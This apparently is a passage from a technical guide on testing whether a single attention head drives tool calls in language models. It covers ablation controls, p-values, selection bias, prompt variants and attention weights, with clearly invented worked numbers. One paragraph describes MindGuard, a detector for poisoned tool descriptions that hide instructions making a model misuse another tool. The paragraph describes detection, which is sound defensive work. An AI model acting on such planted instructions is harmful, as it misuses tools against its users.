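The weakest random control draws heads from the whole model and matches only the number removed, so removing the candidate could do more harm because of the layer it is in. This matters especially when the candidates cluster in certain layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) examined "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences and are more common in late layers. For every layer that lost $k$ receiver heads, the control removed $k$ other heads from the same layer, so the choice of layers could not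 explain a difference in results. When the study removed 512 heads, about 27% of the model, the control had few heads to draw from in some late layers because most of the heads there were receiver heads.

For a single candidate such as L25H6, the same-layer controls are the other 31 heads in layer 25, three of which share its keys and values. If those three also have a similar function, same-layer controls provide a harder test than heads drawn from the whole model. That test is relevant because a claim about one head should distinguish it from its closest neighbours.

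Matching on output size addresses another possibility. Some heads write long vectors into the residual stream and others write almost nothing, so removing them makes changes of very different sizes. A suitable measure is the average length of the change,

$$s_h=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert h(x)_i-\tilde h(x)_i\rVert$$

which uses the same replacement $\tilde h$ as the ablation itself. The controls are then the heads whose $s_h$ is closest to the candidate's. If the candidate still does more damage, the direction of its output must matter as well as its length.

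Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a different control. They looked for heads in Llama3-70B that help it continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA or ABB. They removed heads one by one, starting with the highest patching score. For each of these heads, the control removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero when they removed the high-scoring heads, but in the control they had to remove almost all the heads before it did.

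That contrast is striking, but the lowest-scoring head is a weaker control than a random one. If the selection score tracked damage perfectly, removing any of the other 31 heads in a 32-head layer would do more harm than removing the lowest-scoring one, while removing a head in the middle of the ranking would do more harm than removing a random neighbour only about half the time. If scores can be negative, the lowest-scoring head might even push the model away from the right answer, in which case removing it would help. Such a control shows that the score can distinguish important heads from unimportant ones, but not that the candidate is unusual.

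### A random control can pass the wrong heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives the clearest example of a random control that was not enough. Yin and Steinhardt asked which heads allow a model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To score a head as a function-vector head, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with its average on intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

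They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model they used mean ablation to remove the top 1% to 20% of heads, ranked by either function-vector score or induction score. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage. Removing induction heads did less, but still more than removing random heads, so the induction heads would have passed this test if the experiment had ended there.

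However, heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. The top 2% of function-vector heads typically sat around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the heads that scored highest on the other measure. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but sparing the top induction heads was still very harmful. Removing induction heads had done more harm than removing random ones in the first experiment mostly because some induction heads were also function-vector heads, which random heads seldom are.

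Removing a tool-use head could do more harm than removing a random one because heads that score highly for tool choice may also be good at copying, which random heads usually are not. An experiment could test this by ranking heads by their tool-use score, excluding the best copying heads, and checking whether removing the top remaining heads still does more harm than removing random ones.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested how much the choice of layer matters. For each target layer, they removed random heads from that layer, and drew from other layers only when it had none left. Pythia 6.9B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so removing 1% takes 10 heads from a single layer, while removing 5% takes all 32 and 19 from other layers. At larger percentages this control is severe because it removes all attention in one layer. It shows how sensitive the model is to damage at each depth, but unlike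 the control in *Thought Anchors*, it does not match how the candidate heads are spread over layers.

The answer also depended on the metric. Older work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. Similarly, a head could matter for a tool call's arguments but not for the decision to make the call, so the ablation metric has to match the claim.

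### When the control does as much harm

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective determines whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. The study searched for heads that attend from the noun to the adjective, then disabled their attention by setting the query and key matrices to zero. It used other heads from the same layer as controls. It measured $R^2$, the share of variation in human judgements of word meaning that the model's representations explain.

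In Pythia-14M, a tiny model, the candidates were two heads in the third layer and the controls were the other two heads in that layer. Across training, removing the candidates lowered $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than removing the controls did, which is sizeable because the intact model's $R^2$ reached only 0.15 by the end of training.

In Pythia-410M, the researchers chose six heads whose attention had stayed on the informative word when they changed the sentences. These looked like better candidates than the heads in the smaller model, but removing them lowered $R^2$ by only 0.001 more than the controls did, on average across layers. In the layer whose representations best matched human judgements, there was no difference. Rivière and Trott suggest that the functions of individual heads overlap in the larger model. A null result like this gives no support to the claim that a head is necessary,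 but it does not prove that the head is irrelevant, because other heads can compensate for its loss.

The GPT-2 small audit also had a weak result. It selected heads on one dataset and tested them on another, using a task that involves copying a repeated pattern. The selected heads mattered more for this task than for an unrelated arithmetic task, but only slightly more so than random heads did (p = 0.078). In a preregistered rerun, the p-value was 0.274. Neither result meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

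### How many controls are enough

A simple way to get a p-value is to rank the candidate among its controls:

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of controls, and $b$ is the number whose removal did at least as much harm as the candidate's. Each 1 counts the candidate itself. If the candidate were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks, so it would rank at least this high by chance with probability $p$.

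The formula can't produce a small $p$ from only a few controls. With 20 random draws, $p$ can't go below 1/21, or 0.048, and a single control that does as much harm as the candidate raises it to 0.095. Reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 draws. With only one control, such as the lowest-scoring head in the layer, $p$ for a single candidate can't go below 0.5.

Many studies use far fewer draws than this. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) studied heads that pick out the right option in multiple-choice questions, a task similar to tool choice. Removing all such heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy to near chance. They compared this with five random draws of the same number of heads, so the smallest possible $p$ is 1/6. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* also used five random orderings of the heads and removed progressively more from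 the start of each. The sets in one ordering are nested, so testing more set sizes does not add independent draws.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) applied Yin and Steinhardt's protocol with three random sets for one measure and 16 for another. They plotted the random results as a mean with a band of one standard error. This band doesn't show whether a candidate is unusual, because the standard error measures uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as the number of draws grows. With 16 draws it is a quarter of the standard deviation, so many ordinary sets would lie outside the band.

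For a single head, researchers can remove every other head in turn and obtain the candidate's exact rank, so they don't need to sample. In Qwen3-8B, this gives 1,151 controls and a smallest possible $p$ of 1/1,152, or about 0.0009. Testing each head on 200 prompts takes about 230,000 forward passes if only the first output token matters, fewer than the exhaustive patching described earlier for 300 pairs. Sets of heads do require sampling, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose five heads from 1,152.

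In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) removed each of the 48 heads in Pythia-70M in turn to test whether induction heads make a model worse at predicting human reading times. On one set of reading data, removing the heads with the strongest induction behaviour improved the predictions most, as they expected. The pattern did not hold consistently across other models, training stages and datasets, and they concluded that specific heads could not explain the decline in prediction. Because they had a result for every head, they could test whether the strength of a head's induction behaviour was related to the effect of removing it. A few random controls would only have given a baseline.

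An exact rank also shows how easily a head can pass a conventional significance threshold. In Qwen3-8B, the head whose removal does the 57th most harm would still have a $p$ of 0.049. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, and found that most contributed very little. If most heads in a tool-calling model are similarly unimportant, a head can easily matter more than a typical one. To single out one head, researchers also need to report how much more harm its removal does than removing its nearest rivals.

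### Selection bias and held-out prompts

These calculations are valid only if researchers select the head on one set of prompts and test it on another. Suppose they ablate all 1,152 heads and choose the one that lowers the call rate most. On those same prompts, that head does more harm than every random control by construction, so $p$ is 1/1,152 even if no head has any real effect.

The apparent effect can also be large. Suppose no head matters on average, but removing any head changes the call rate on a particular set of prompts by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If these changes are independent and normally distributed, the largest drop among 1,152 heads will average about 10 points. On new prompts, the expected drop for the same head is zero.

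Choosing heads by another method, such as patching or direct logit attribution, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A head may happen to score well by several methods on the same few unusual prompts. The solution is to choose the candidate, the ablation method and the metric using one set of prompts, then measure the damage for the candidate and all the controls on another set.

Some held-out sets are stricter tests than others. Yang and colleagues selected heads on 20 prompts and ablated them on 20 others of the same type. This guards against selecting heads by chance, but not against selecting heads that serve only that type of prompt. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to score function-vector heads and 19 other tasks to test them, with 100 prompts for each. For tool use, randomly splitting prompts made from one template would put near-copies in both sets, so it would be better to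 keep all requests involving a given tool in the same set.

Researchers who test their top five heads and report the best one should also multiply its $p$ by five, a standard correction for repeated tests. With 31 same-layer controls, even a head whose removal does more harm than removing any of the controls would then have $p=0.16$.

### Damage to tool use and damage to everything else

A head can pass on held-out prompts because the model needs it for almost everything, as with the universal heads described earlier. A specificity score subtracts the damage to other abilities. To compare tasks with different baselines, first express the damage to task $k$ as a share of what the intact model could lose:

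$$d_k=\frac{s_k^{\text{intact}}-s_k^{\text{ablated}}}{s_k^{\text{intact}}-s_k^{\text{chance}}},\qquad \text{specificity}=d_{\text{tool}}-\max_{k\neq\text{tool}}d_k$$

$s_k$ is the score on the task, and the chance score is what guessing would achieve. The comparison should include plain answering, JSON output without tools, and exact copying, since each tests an ability that a tool call also needs. Subtracting the largest damage instead of the average prevents several easy comparisons from hiding one serious failure.

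Each comparison task needs room for the score to fall. The GPT-2 small audit calls a lack of room a floor effect. A model that can hardly do arithmetic can't get much worse at it, so if removing a head leaves arithmetic scores unchanged, that doesn't show the head is specific to another task. *Thought Anchors* avoids scores near either extreme by using only problems that the intact model solves between 10% and 90% of the time. If a model calls a tool on every prompt by a wide margin, removing a head may not change the call rate, so the logit difference is worth reporting too.

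The specificity score needs its own controls because some tasks are more fragile than others. When Bair and colleagues removed random heads, scores fell by about 6 points in school mathematics but only 0.21 on a broad test of academic knowledge, so even random heads look somewhat specific to mathematics. The damage also varied widely between random sets, with a standard deviation of 5.82 points for mathematics. Computing the specificity score for every control head and ranking the candidate among them accounts for both the difference between tasks and the variation between random sets.

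### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers search a model's 1,152 heads by patching on one set of prompts, and L25H6 ranks first. They decide to test only this head, using mean ablation and a balanced reference set. The held-out set has 200 requests that need tools that did not appear in the search.

The intact model makes a call on 188 of the 200 requests, or 94%. Without L25H6 it makes a call on 122, or 61%, a drop of 33 points. Removing the head changes the response from a call to text on 70 requests and from text to a call on 4. These counts give a standard error of about 3.6 points for the drop and a 95% interval of roughly 26 to 40 points. The drop was 41 points on the original search prompts, so most of the effect remains on these requests.

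The researchers then remove other heads one at a time.

| Controls | Number | At least as harmful as L25H6 | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring head in layer 25 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| Random heads from the whole model | 20 | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| All other heads in layer 25 | 31 | 0 | 1/32 = 0.031 |
| Heads closest in output size | 40 | 1 | 2/41 = 0.049 |
| All other heads in the model | 1,151 | 5 | 6/1,152 = 0.005 |

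The last row is the most informative because it shows that removing L25H6 does more harm than removing all but five other heads in the model, which the 20 random draws could not have shown. Three of those five heads are in the first two layers, and removing any one of those three ruins performance on every task.

Next come the comparison tasks. The chance score is close to zero for all of them.

| Task | Intact | Without L25H6 | Damage as a share |
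|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 94 | 61 | 0.351 |
| Plain answering | 80 | 78 | 0.025 |
| JSON without tools | 95 | 74 | 0.221 |
| Exact copying | 98 | 95 | 0.031 |

The specificity of L25H6 is 0.351 − 0.221, or 0.130. Seventeen other heads score at least as high, so its rank-based $p$ is 18/1,152, or 0.016. Without the JSON task, its specificity would have been 0.320, and L25H6 would have looked like a dedicated tool-use head.

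It's reasonable to conclude that L25H6 matters for tool calls on these prompts, and that its position, its output size and the bias of the search don't explain why. But the model still makes most of its calls without the head, and removing it damages ordinary JSON 63% as much as it damages tool calls. The evidence supports calling L25H6 a head that contributes to structured output and matters somewhat more for tool calls, but not the head responsible for them.

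## Does the result survive new wording, a new tool order and a new format?

Held-out prompts guard against choosing a head by luck, but they usually resemble the prompts that researchers used to find it. If every request begins with "Save", every list starts with the right tool and every call is in JSON, a head that responds to just one of these features will pass the held-out test. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that an intervention's effect can replicate on a fresh sample and still vary across different kinds of prompt. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature of the prompts at a time.

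| Change | Example | What a head that fails may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased request | "Save the function in solve.py" becomes "Put the function into solve.py" | One word |
| Renamed tool | `write_file` becomes `output_text` | The tokens of one name |
| Reordered tools | The needed tool moves from first to last | A position in the list |
| New call format | A JSON object becomes a line of Python | The format template |
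| New domain | Coding requests become hotel bookings | A topic |

Changing several features at once makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. Gong and colleagues' layer-24 vector suppressed far fewer calls in customer-service conversations than on coding prompts, but those conversations were also longer and offered more tools, so the topic may not be the cause.

Researchers have to adapt their measurements when they change the prompts. A renamed tool may begin with a different token, and a new format may open calls with a different marker, so they must score the new token. If they use mean ablation, they should also compute the average from prompts in the new format, because an average from the old prompts would carry information about the old format into the new one. The intact model must still make the right call on the changed prompts, since a head can't support behaviour that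 no longer occurs.

### Ordering six tools

Six tools can appear in 6! = 720 orders. Testing all of them on 200 requests would take 144,000 prompts, so researchers need a smaller set. Here are two ways to choose six orders:

| Order | Rotations | Balanced Latin square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F | A B F C E D |
| 2 | B C D E F A | B C A D F E |
| 3 | C D E F A B | C D B E A F |
| 4 | D E F A B C | D E C F B A |
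| 5 | E F A B C D | E F D A C B |
| 6 | F A B C D E | F A E B D C |

Both put every tool in every position once. In the rotations, however, B comes directly after A in five of the six orders. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the model processes B's description with access to A's in those five orders, and the reverse happens only once. An effect of this pairing could therefore be mistaken for a property of B.

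In the balanced Latin square, each tool directly follows every other tool exactly once. In this particular square, each tool also comes before every other tool in three of the six orders and after it in the other three. The square needs no more orders than the rotations, so it is the better default. It doesn't cover every ordering of three or more tools, but testing a random sample of the 720 possible orders can show whether the missing ones matter.

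In this example with invented numbers, the score is the logit of the needed tool's name minus the average logit of the other five names. A head that adds 3.0 to the logit of whichever tool name is listed first raises the score by 3.0 if that tool is the needed one. Otherwise, it raises the average of the other five by 3.0/5, which lowers the score by 0.6.

| What the head does | Needed tool C is first | Needed tool C is elsewhere | Mean over six orders, C needed | Mean over six orders, each tool needed in turn |
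|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3.0 to the first tool listed | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adds 3.0 to tool C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Adds 1.5 to the tool the request needs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the needed tool always came first, the head that follows position would look twice as important as the one that follows the request. Reordering the tools shows that this head is following position. Reordering alone does not identify the head that always favours tool C, because every request in the first three columns of numbers needs C. Detecting that head requires varying the request as well, which takes 36 prompts for six tools in six orders.

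### How much the order affects the model's choice

Order effects in tool choice can be large. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from a public marketplace and collected 100 requests per group that any of the five could answer. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. They measured bias as the distance between the model's choices and an even split:

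$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{5}\right|$$

$P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$ when measuring tool bias, and the share that went to whichever tool was in position $i$ when measuring position bias. A model that always chose the first tool would have a position bias of 0.8, the maximum, and a tool bias of 0; these scores would be reversed for a model that always chose the same tool regardless of its position.

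Across seven models, average tool bias ranged from 0.249 to 0.370. Average position bias ranged from 0.168 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.504 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If all the excess went to one position, a bias of 0.504 would mean that position received about 70% of choices instead of 20%. Position mattered most in groups where the model had no clear favourite. Order probably matters less when only one tool can do the job, so these figures are better seen as a warning than as an estimate for ordinary requests.

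Blankenstein and colleagues also compared rotating the tool list with ordering it randomly in GPT-3.5. No tool's share of choices changed by more than about ten percentage points, which suggests that neighbouring tools had little influence on which tool the model chose. The study did not examine individual heads, so it doesn't rule out an influence on them.

In the study's other experiments, scrambling the descriptions of tools and parameters shifted 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices on average. Changing only the names had smaller but more erratic effects, so renaming is a relatively gentle test. If a head no longer affects the model's choice after the tools are renamed, but the model still chooses correctly, the head probably depended on the old names. Random strings are harder to copy than ordinary words, so short, neutral names are better here than the 20-character strings used in the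 study.

A preference for one tool can also come from training. After further training on text full of one tool's description, Qwen3-8B chose that tool in 12.8% of cases, up from 0.6%. A head that contributes to such a preference would behave like the head in the example above that always favours tool C.

*Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that when two older models selected objects from a list, both the position and the identity of an object affected whether they selected it. The biases differed between the models, so a head's success in an ordering test on one model is poor evidence about how a head in another model would do.

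### Adding up scores across token positions

Position can also mislead researchers when they patch a head at many tokens and add up the results. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two such errors. A component that helps at one token and harms at another can have a total near zero, and a component with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

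They measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John". They scored edges, which are the connections between components, and compared the top 1% under different ways of adding up the scores. Allowing positive and negative scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the list, while using different subsets of the data with the same method changed 3.9%. Counting each edge's effects at all positions instead of only its largest effect changed 17.5% of the list, compared with 3.6% for different subsets.

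Researchers can divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence or a date, and score each span separately. A tool prompt would have one span for each tool segment, one for the format template and one for the request. The spans can vary in length between prompts but must always come in the same order, so prompts with different tool orders need separate analyses. Researchers can then compare the scores by tool or by position. They don't need spans if they patch a head only at the decision token.

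### Whether the same heads turn up again

Researchers can also repeat the whole search on each variant and see whether it finds the same heads. The usual measure of agreement between two lists $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten heads with seven in common have a Jaccard index of 7/13, or 0.54. The index exceeds 0.8 only if the lists have at least nine heads in common.

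Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that searches can produce different results even when the wording stays the same. They studied circuits, sets of connected components that together perform a task, in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They used gradient approximations to find the connections between components in each circuit.

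| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset, with replacement | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Surprisingly, paraphrasing did less damage than resampling. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. But the comparison is rough because they paraphrased prompts for only two of their three tasks.

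Part of the instability comes from real variation between prompts. In exact measurements of edge effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. If a head's exact effect had a standard deviation of half its mean, averaging over 200 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 3.5% of the mean, so it is feasible to measure one head's effect precisely. Selecting a set of components is less reliable, because small errors can move components near the cut-off into or out of the set.

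They recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For a claim about one head, it would be simpler to report how often that head ranks first across the resamples.

A later study, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), casts doubt on the reassuring result for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, built from several sentence templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues argue that averaging over templates cannot identify a single circuit for the task, and that finding a complete one may be infeasible because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

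This need not mean that the model uses different heads, because a head can stay in use while its connections change. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such a case in the "Mary" and "John" circuit (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). The accepted explanation was that the circuit suppresses the repeated name and outputs the other one. They added sentences that repeated the right name too, which should have made this strategy fail, but GPT-2 small still scored the right name higher. The circuits they found for the new prompts contained all 26 components of the original. The number of connections rose from 110 to 120 with one extra mention of the right name, and to 130 with two.

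The same study shows how an intervention can create false evidence of generality. Nainani and colleagues tested the original circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. When the prompt mentioned the right name two extra times, that name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.174 in the circuit but only 1.227 in the full model. The ablation had made the problem easier by blocking the paths from the extra mentions, so that only the wrong name could still trigger suppression. The same mistake could occur with a tool list if a circuit were found with the needed tool in one position and then tested with information from the other positions cut off. A circuit that outperforms the intact model on a variant is therefore a warning sign.

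They also found that GPT-2 small did better when the right name came first, and they traced this to L2H2, a head that responded mainly to whichever name came first. An order effect in a model's output can therefore depend heavily on one head, and researchers who search only on prompts with a fixed order might mistake such a head for one that selects the right answer.

### Heads that work in every format but write different things

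A head may matter in every format but produce a different output in each. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied how models infer a relation, such as "opposite of", from a few examples. They tested seven relations in four Llama and Qwen models, using open-ended questions in English and in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

They ranked the heads in two ways. One ranking used each head's average patching effect across all the formats. The other used the similarity of a head's outputs on different prompts:

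$$\text{RSA}_h=\rho\left(\cos\left(h(x),h(x')\right),\ \mathbb{1}[c(x)=c(x')]\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation over all pairs of prompts $x$ and $x'$, and the last term is 1 if both prompts use the same relation and 0 otherwise. A high score means the head's output depends more on the relation than on the format. In every model, the two rankings shared no heads in their top five and at most four in their top 20.

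The heads with the largest patching effects and the heads with the most consistent outputs had different effects when their outputs were added to another prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the function vector, which is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest patching effects. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty" after examples of both opposites and French translations. A function vector for opposites taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in that format began with a bracket. Vectors from the heads with the most consistent outputs raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

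The consistent heads had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, and patching from one format into another still identified the heads behind the function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the heads that drive the behaviour are different from those that represent the relation abstractly.

If removing a head reduced tool calls in both JSON and Python formats, this would support the claim that the head contributes to calls in both. However, the head might promote a different opening marker in each format rather than represent the need for a tool independently of format. Computing the similarity score with "needs a tool" in place of the relation would help distinguish these possibilities.

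### Reporting stability

An average over all variants can hide a complete failure on one of them. Researchers should report the head's effect on each variant with an interval, along with the worst result and whether the effect always has the same sign. Here are invented results for L25H6, continuing the earlier ablation example, with 200 requests in each row:

| Variant | Calls, intact (%) | Calls without L25H6 (%) | Drop in points, with 95% interval | Rank among 1,152 heads |
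|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 61 | 33 (26 to 40) | 6 |
| Paraphrased requests | 92 | 63 | 29 (22 to 36) | 8 |
| Renamed tools | 93 | 61 | 32 (25 to 39) | 6 |
| Needed tool listed last | 91 | 66 | 25 (18 to 32) | 11 |
| Calls written in Python | 90 | 86 | 4 (−1 to 9) | 240 |
| New domain | 88 | 66 | 22 (15 to 29) | 14 |

The effect of removing L25H6 nearly disappears when the format changes, and the interval for that row includes zero. The result is therefore not robust to format, even though the average drop on the five variants is 22 points and every estimate is positive. Removing the head also damaged ordinary JSON in the earlier example, so it probably supports JSON output more than tool calls in general. The logit difference would help to confirm this.

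Picking the worst of six noisy results creates the same selection bias as picking the best head in a search. With a standard error of about 3.5 points, chance can't explain a fall from 33 points to 4, but it could explain much of a fall from 33 to 25. Retesting the worst variant on new requests avoids the bias.

A rank correlation between the scores of all heads on two variants shows whether the whole ranking is stable. When most heads have almost no effect, as Opiełka and colleagues found with patching, their order is mostly noise, so the correlation may be low even if the important heads keep their ranks. It can also be high when one head's score collapses, because a single head among 1,152 barely changes the total. It is therefore best to also report the correlation for the top heads and the candidate's own rank.

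### When failure refutes the claim

Failure to replicate on a variant is informative only if the intact model still makes the right calls and the test includes enough prompts to detect an effect. Whether the failure then refutes the researchers' claim depends on how broad that claim is. The result with Python calls refutes the claim that L25H6 supports tool calls in any format, but not the narrower claim that it supports calls in JSON. The narrower claim would still be useful to a developer whose system always uses JSON.

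Other failures are reasons to drop the claim entirely. If a head matters on any prompt containing "Save", whether or not the prompt offers tools, and stops mattering when "Save" becomes "Put", it is responding to the word. A head that always supports the first tool in the list may explain a bias, but it does not select the tool the request needs. A reversed effect is more damaging to the claim than a missing one. If removing a head makes tool calls more common in a new format, the head does not generally support them, even if its average effect across formats is positive.

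Researchers should state a claim's intended scope before testing the variants, because they could defend almost any claim by adding an exception after each failure. If they later narrow the claim, they should test it on new variants. For example, if L25H6 specifically supports calls in JSON, its effect should reappear with a different JSON template and opening marker, and should remain small when calls use XML.

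## What do the head's attention patterns show, and what can they not show?

In the invented example above, removing L25H6 hardly affected calls written in Python. The ablation did not show why, but the head may take most of its information from the JSON format template. Its attention pattern is the obvious place to check, and a single forward pass gives the patterns for every head. These patterns are easy to misread because they show where a head attends but not what it writes to the residual stream.

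### Summing one row by segment

A head's attention pattern has one row of weights $A_{ij}$ for each token position $i$. The relevant row is the decision token's. This token is the last prompt token when studying whether to call a tool, and the token just before the tool's name when studying which tool to call.

A tool segment may run to a hundred tokens or more, so it helps to add up the weights within each segment $S$:

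$$a_S=\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}$$

The role instructions, the format template and the request each get an attention total too. Longer segments tend to receive more attention because they contain more tokens. The fairest comparison therefore keeps the tool list fixed and changes the request, so that the same segment describes the needed tool in one prompt and an unneeded tool in the other.

### Attention to the first token

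In most heads, the largest share goes to the first token of the prompt. Researchers call a token that draws a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt. They also used a measure from earlier work, the sink rate:

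$$\text{sink rate}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}A^{(\ell,h)}_{i1}>0.3\right]$$

In the 405-billion-parameter model, about 80% of heads across all layers gave the first token more than 30% of their attention, averaged over all positions in a text.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to attend somewhere. They describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the first token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends to the first token.

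A high first-token share therefore often means that a head is nearly idle on that prompt. We should exclude this share when comparing tool segments but still record it, because a drop on tool prompts may be the clearest sign that the head has become active. We should not delete the first token from the prompt instead, because attention patterns became much smoother when Barbero and colleagues did this in Gemma 7B. Another token would probably also take over as the sink, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) shows that a sink forms at the first position within two layers even without a special start token. The sink may also carry global information that affects the output, according to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text.

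Other tokens can act as sinks too, and they can badly distort totals for tool segments. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to detect poisoned tool descriptions, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to make the model misuse another tool. It adds up the squared attention weights from the call's tokens to each tool's text. Squaring reduces the influence of many tiny weights, so ten weights of 0.01 contribute 0.001 in total, while a single weight of 0.1 contributes 0.01. The detector raises an alarm if the total for a tool the model did not call is high compared with the combined total for the request and the called tool.

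Wang and colleagues' sink filter takes the 80 tokens that receive the most attention and removes those that receive it evenly from many positions. Without the filter, average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell by 36% on Qwen3-8B. It fell by the same amount when they removed tokens for receiving a lot of attention without testing for evenness, presumably because this also discards informative tokens. They combine the layers into one matrix and do not examine individual heads. They treat attention as a practical signal and acknowledge that it is not strictly causal.

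### Weighting by the size of what the head writes

The apostrophe head illustrates a general problem with attention weights. A large weight on a short vector contributes little to the head's output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead. Summed over a segment, their measure is

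$$b_S=\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O W_V x_j\rVert$$

Earlier studies of BERT had found very high attention to the separator tokens that mark the ends of passages. A later analysis that also measured vector lengths found that the separators contributed little, because their attention weights and vector lengths largely cancelled out (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

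Here are invented numbers for L25H6 at the call decision, on a prompt with two tools.

| Segment | Attention share | Share without the first token | Average vector length | Size written, $b_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Role instructions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Needed tool | 0.06 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.30 |
| Other tool | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Format template | 0.12 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 0.72 |
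| Request | 0.05 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| Start of the reply | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

The format template accounts for nearly half of the total size of what L25H6 writes (0.72 of 1.50), which fits the earlier finding that the head mainly supports JSON. The needed tool's segment accounts for another fifth. The head looks mostly idle if we look only at its raw attention weights.

Measuring a vector's size still leaves out its direction. Vectors from different tokens can cancel, so $b_S$ is only an upper limit on the length of what the head writes from a segment. A long vector may also have no effect on the call-opening marker. The score $\phi_j$ in LOCOS, described earlier, measures the direct effect on one output token, but not effects that pass through later layers.

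### Comparing correct and wrong calls

Wrong calls are especially informative about tool choice because a head that follows the request and a head that follows the model's eventual choice then attend to different segments, whereas on correct calls they attend to the same one. A head that attends to the wrongly chosen tool may be contributing to the error. A head that still attends to the right tool may be writing useful information that the rest of the model overrides, or it may be writing nothing useful.

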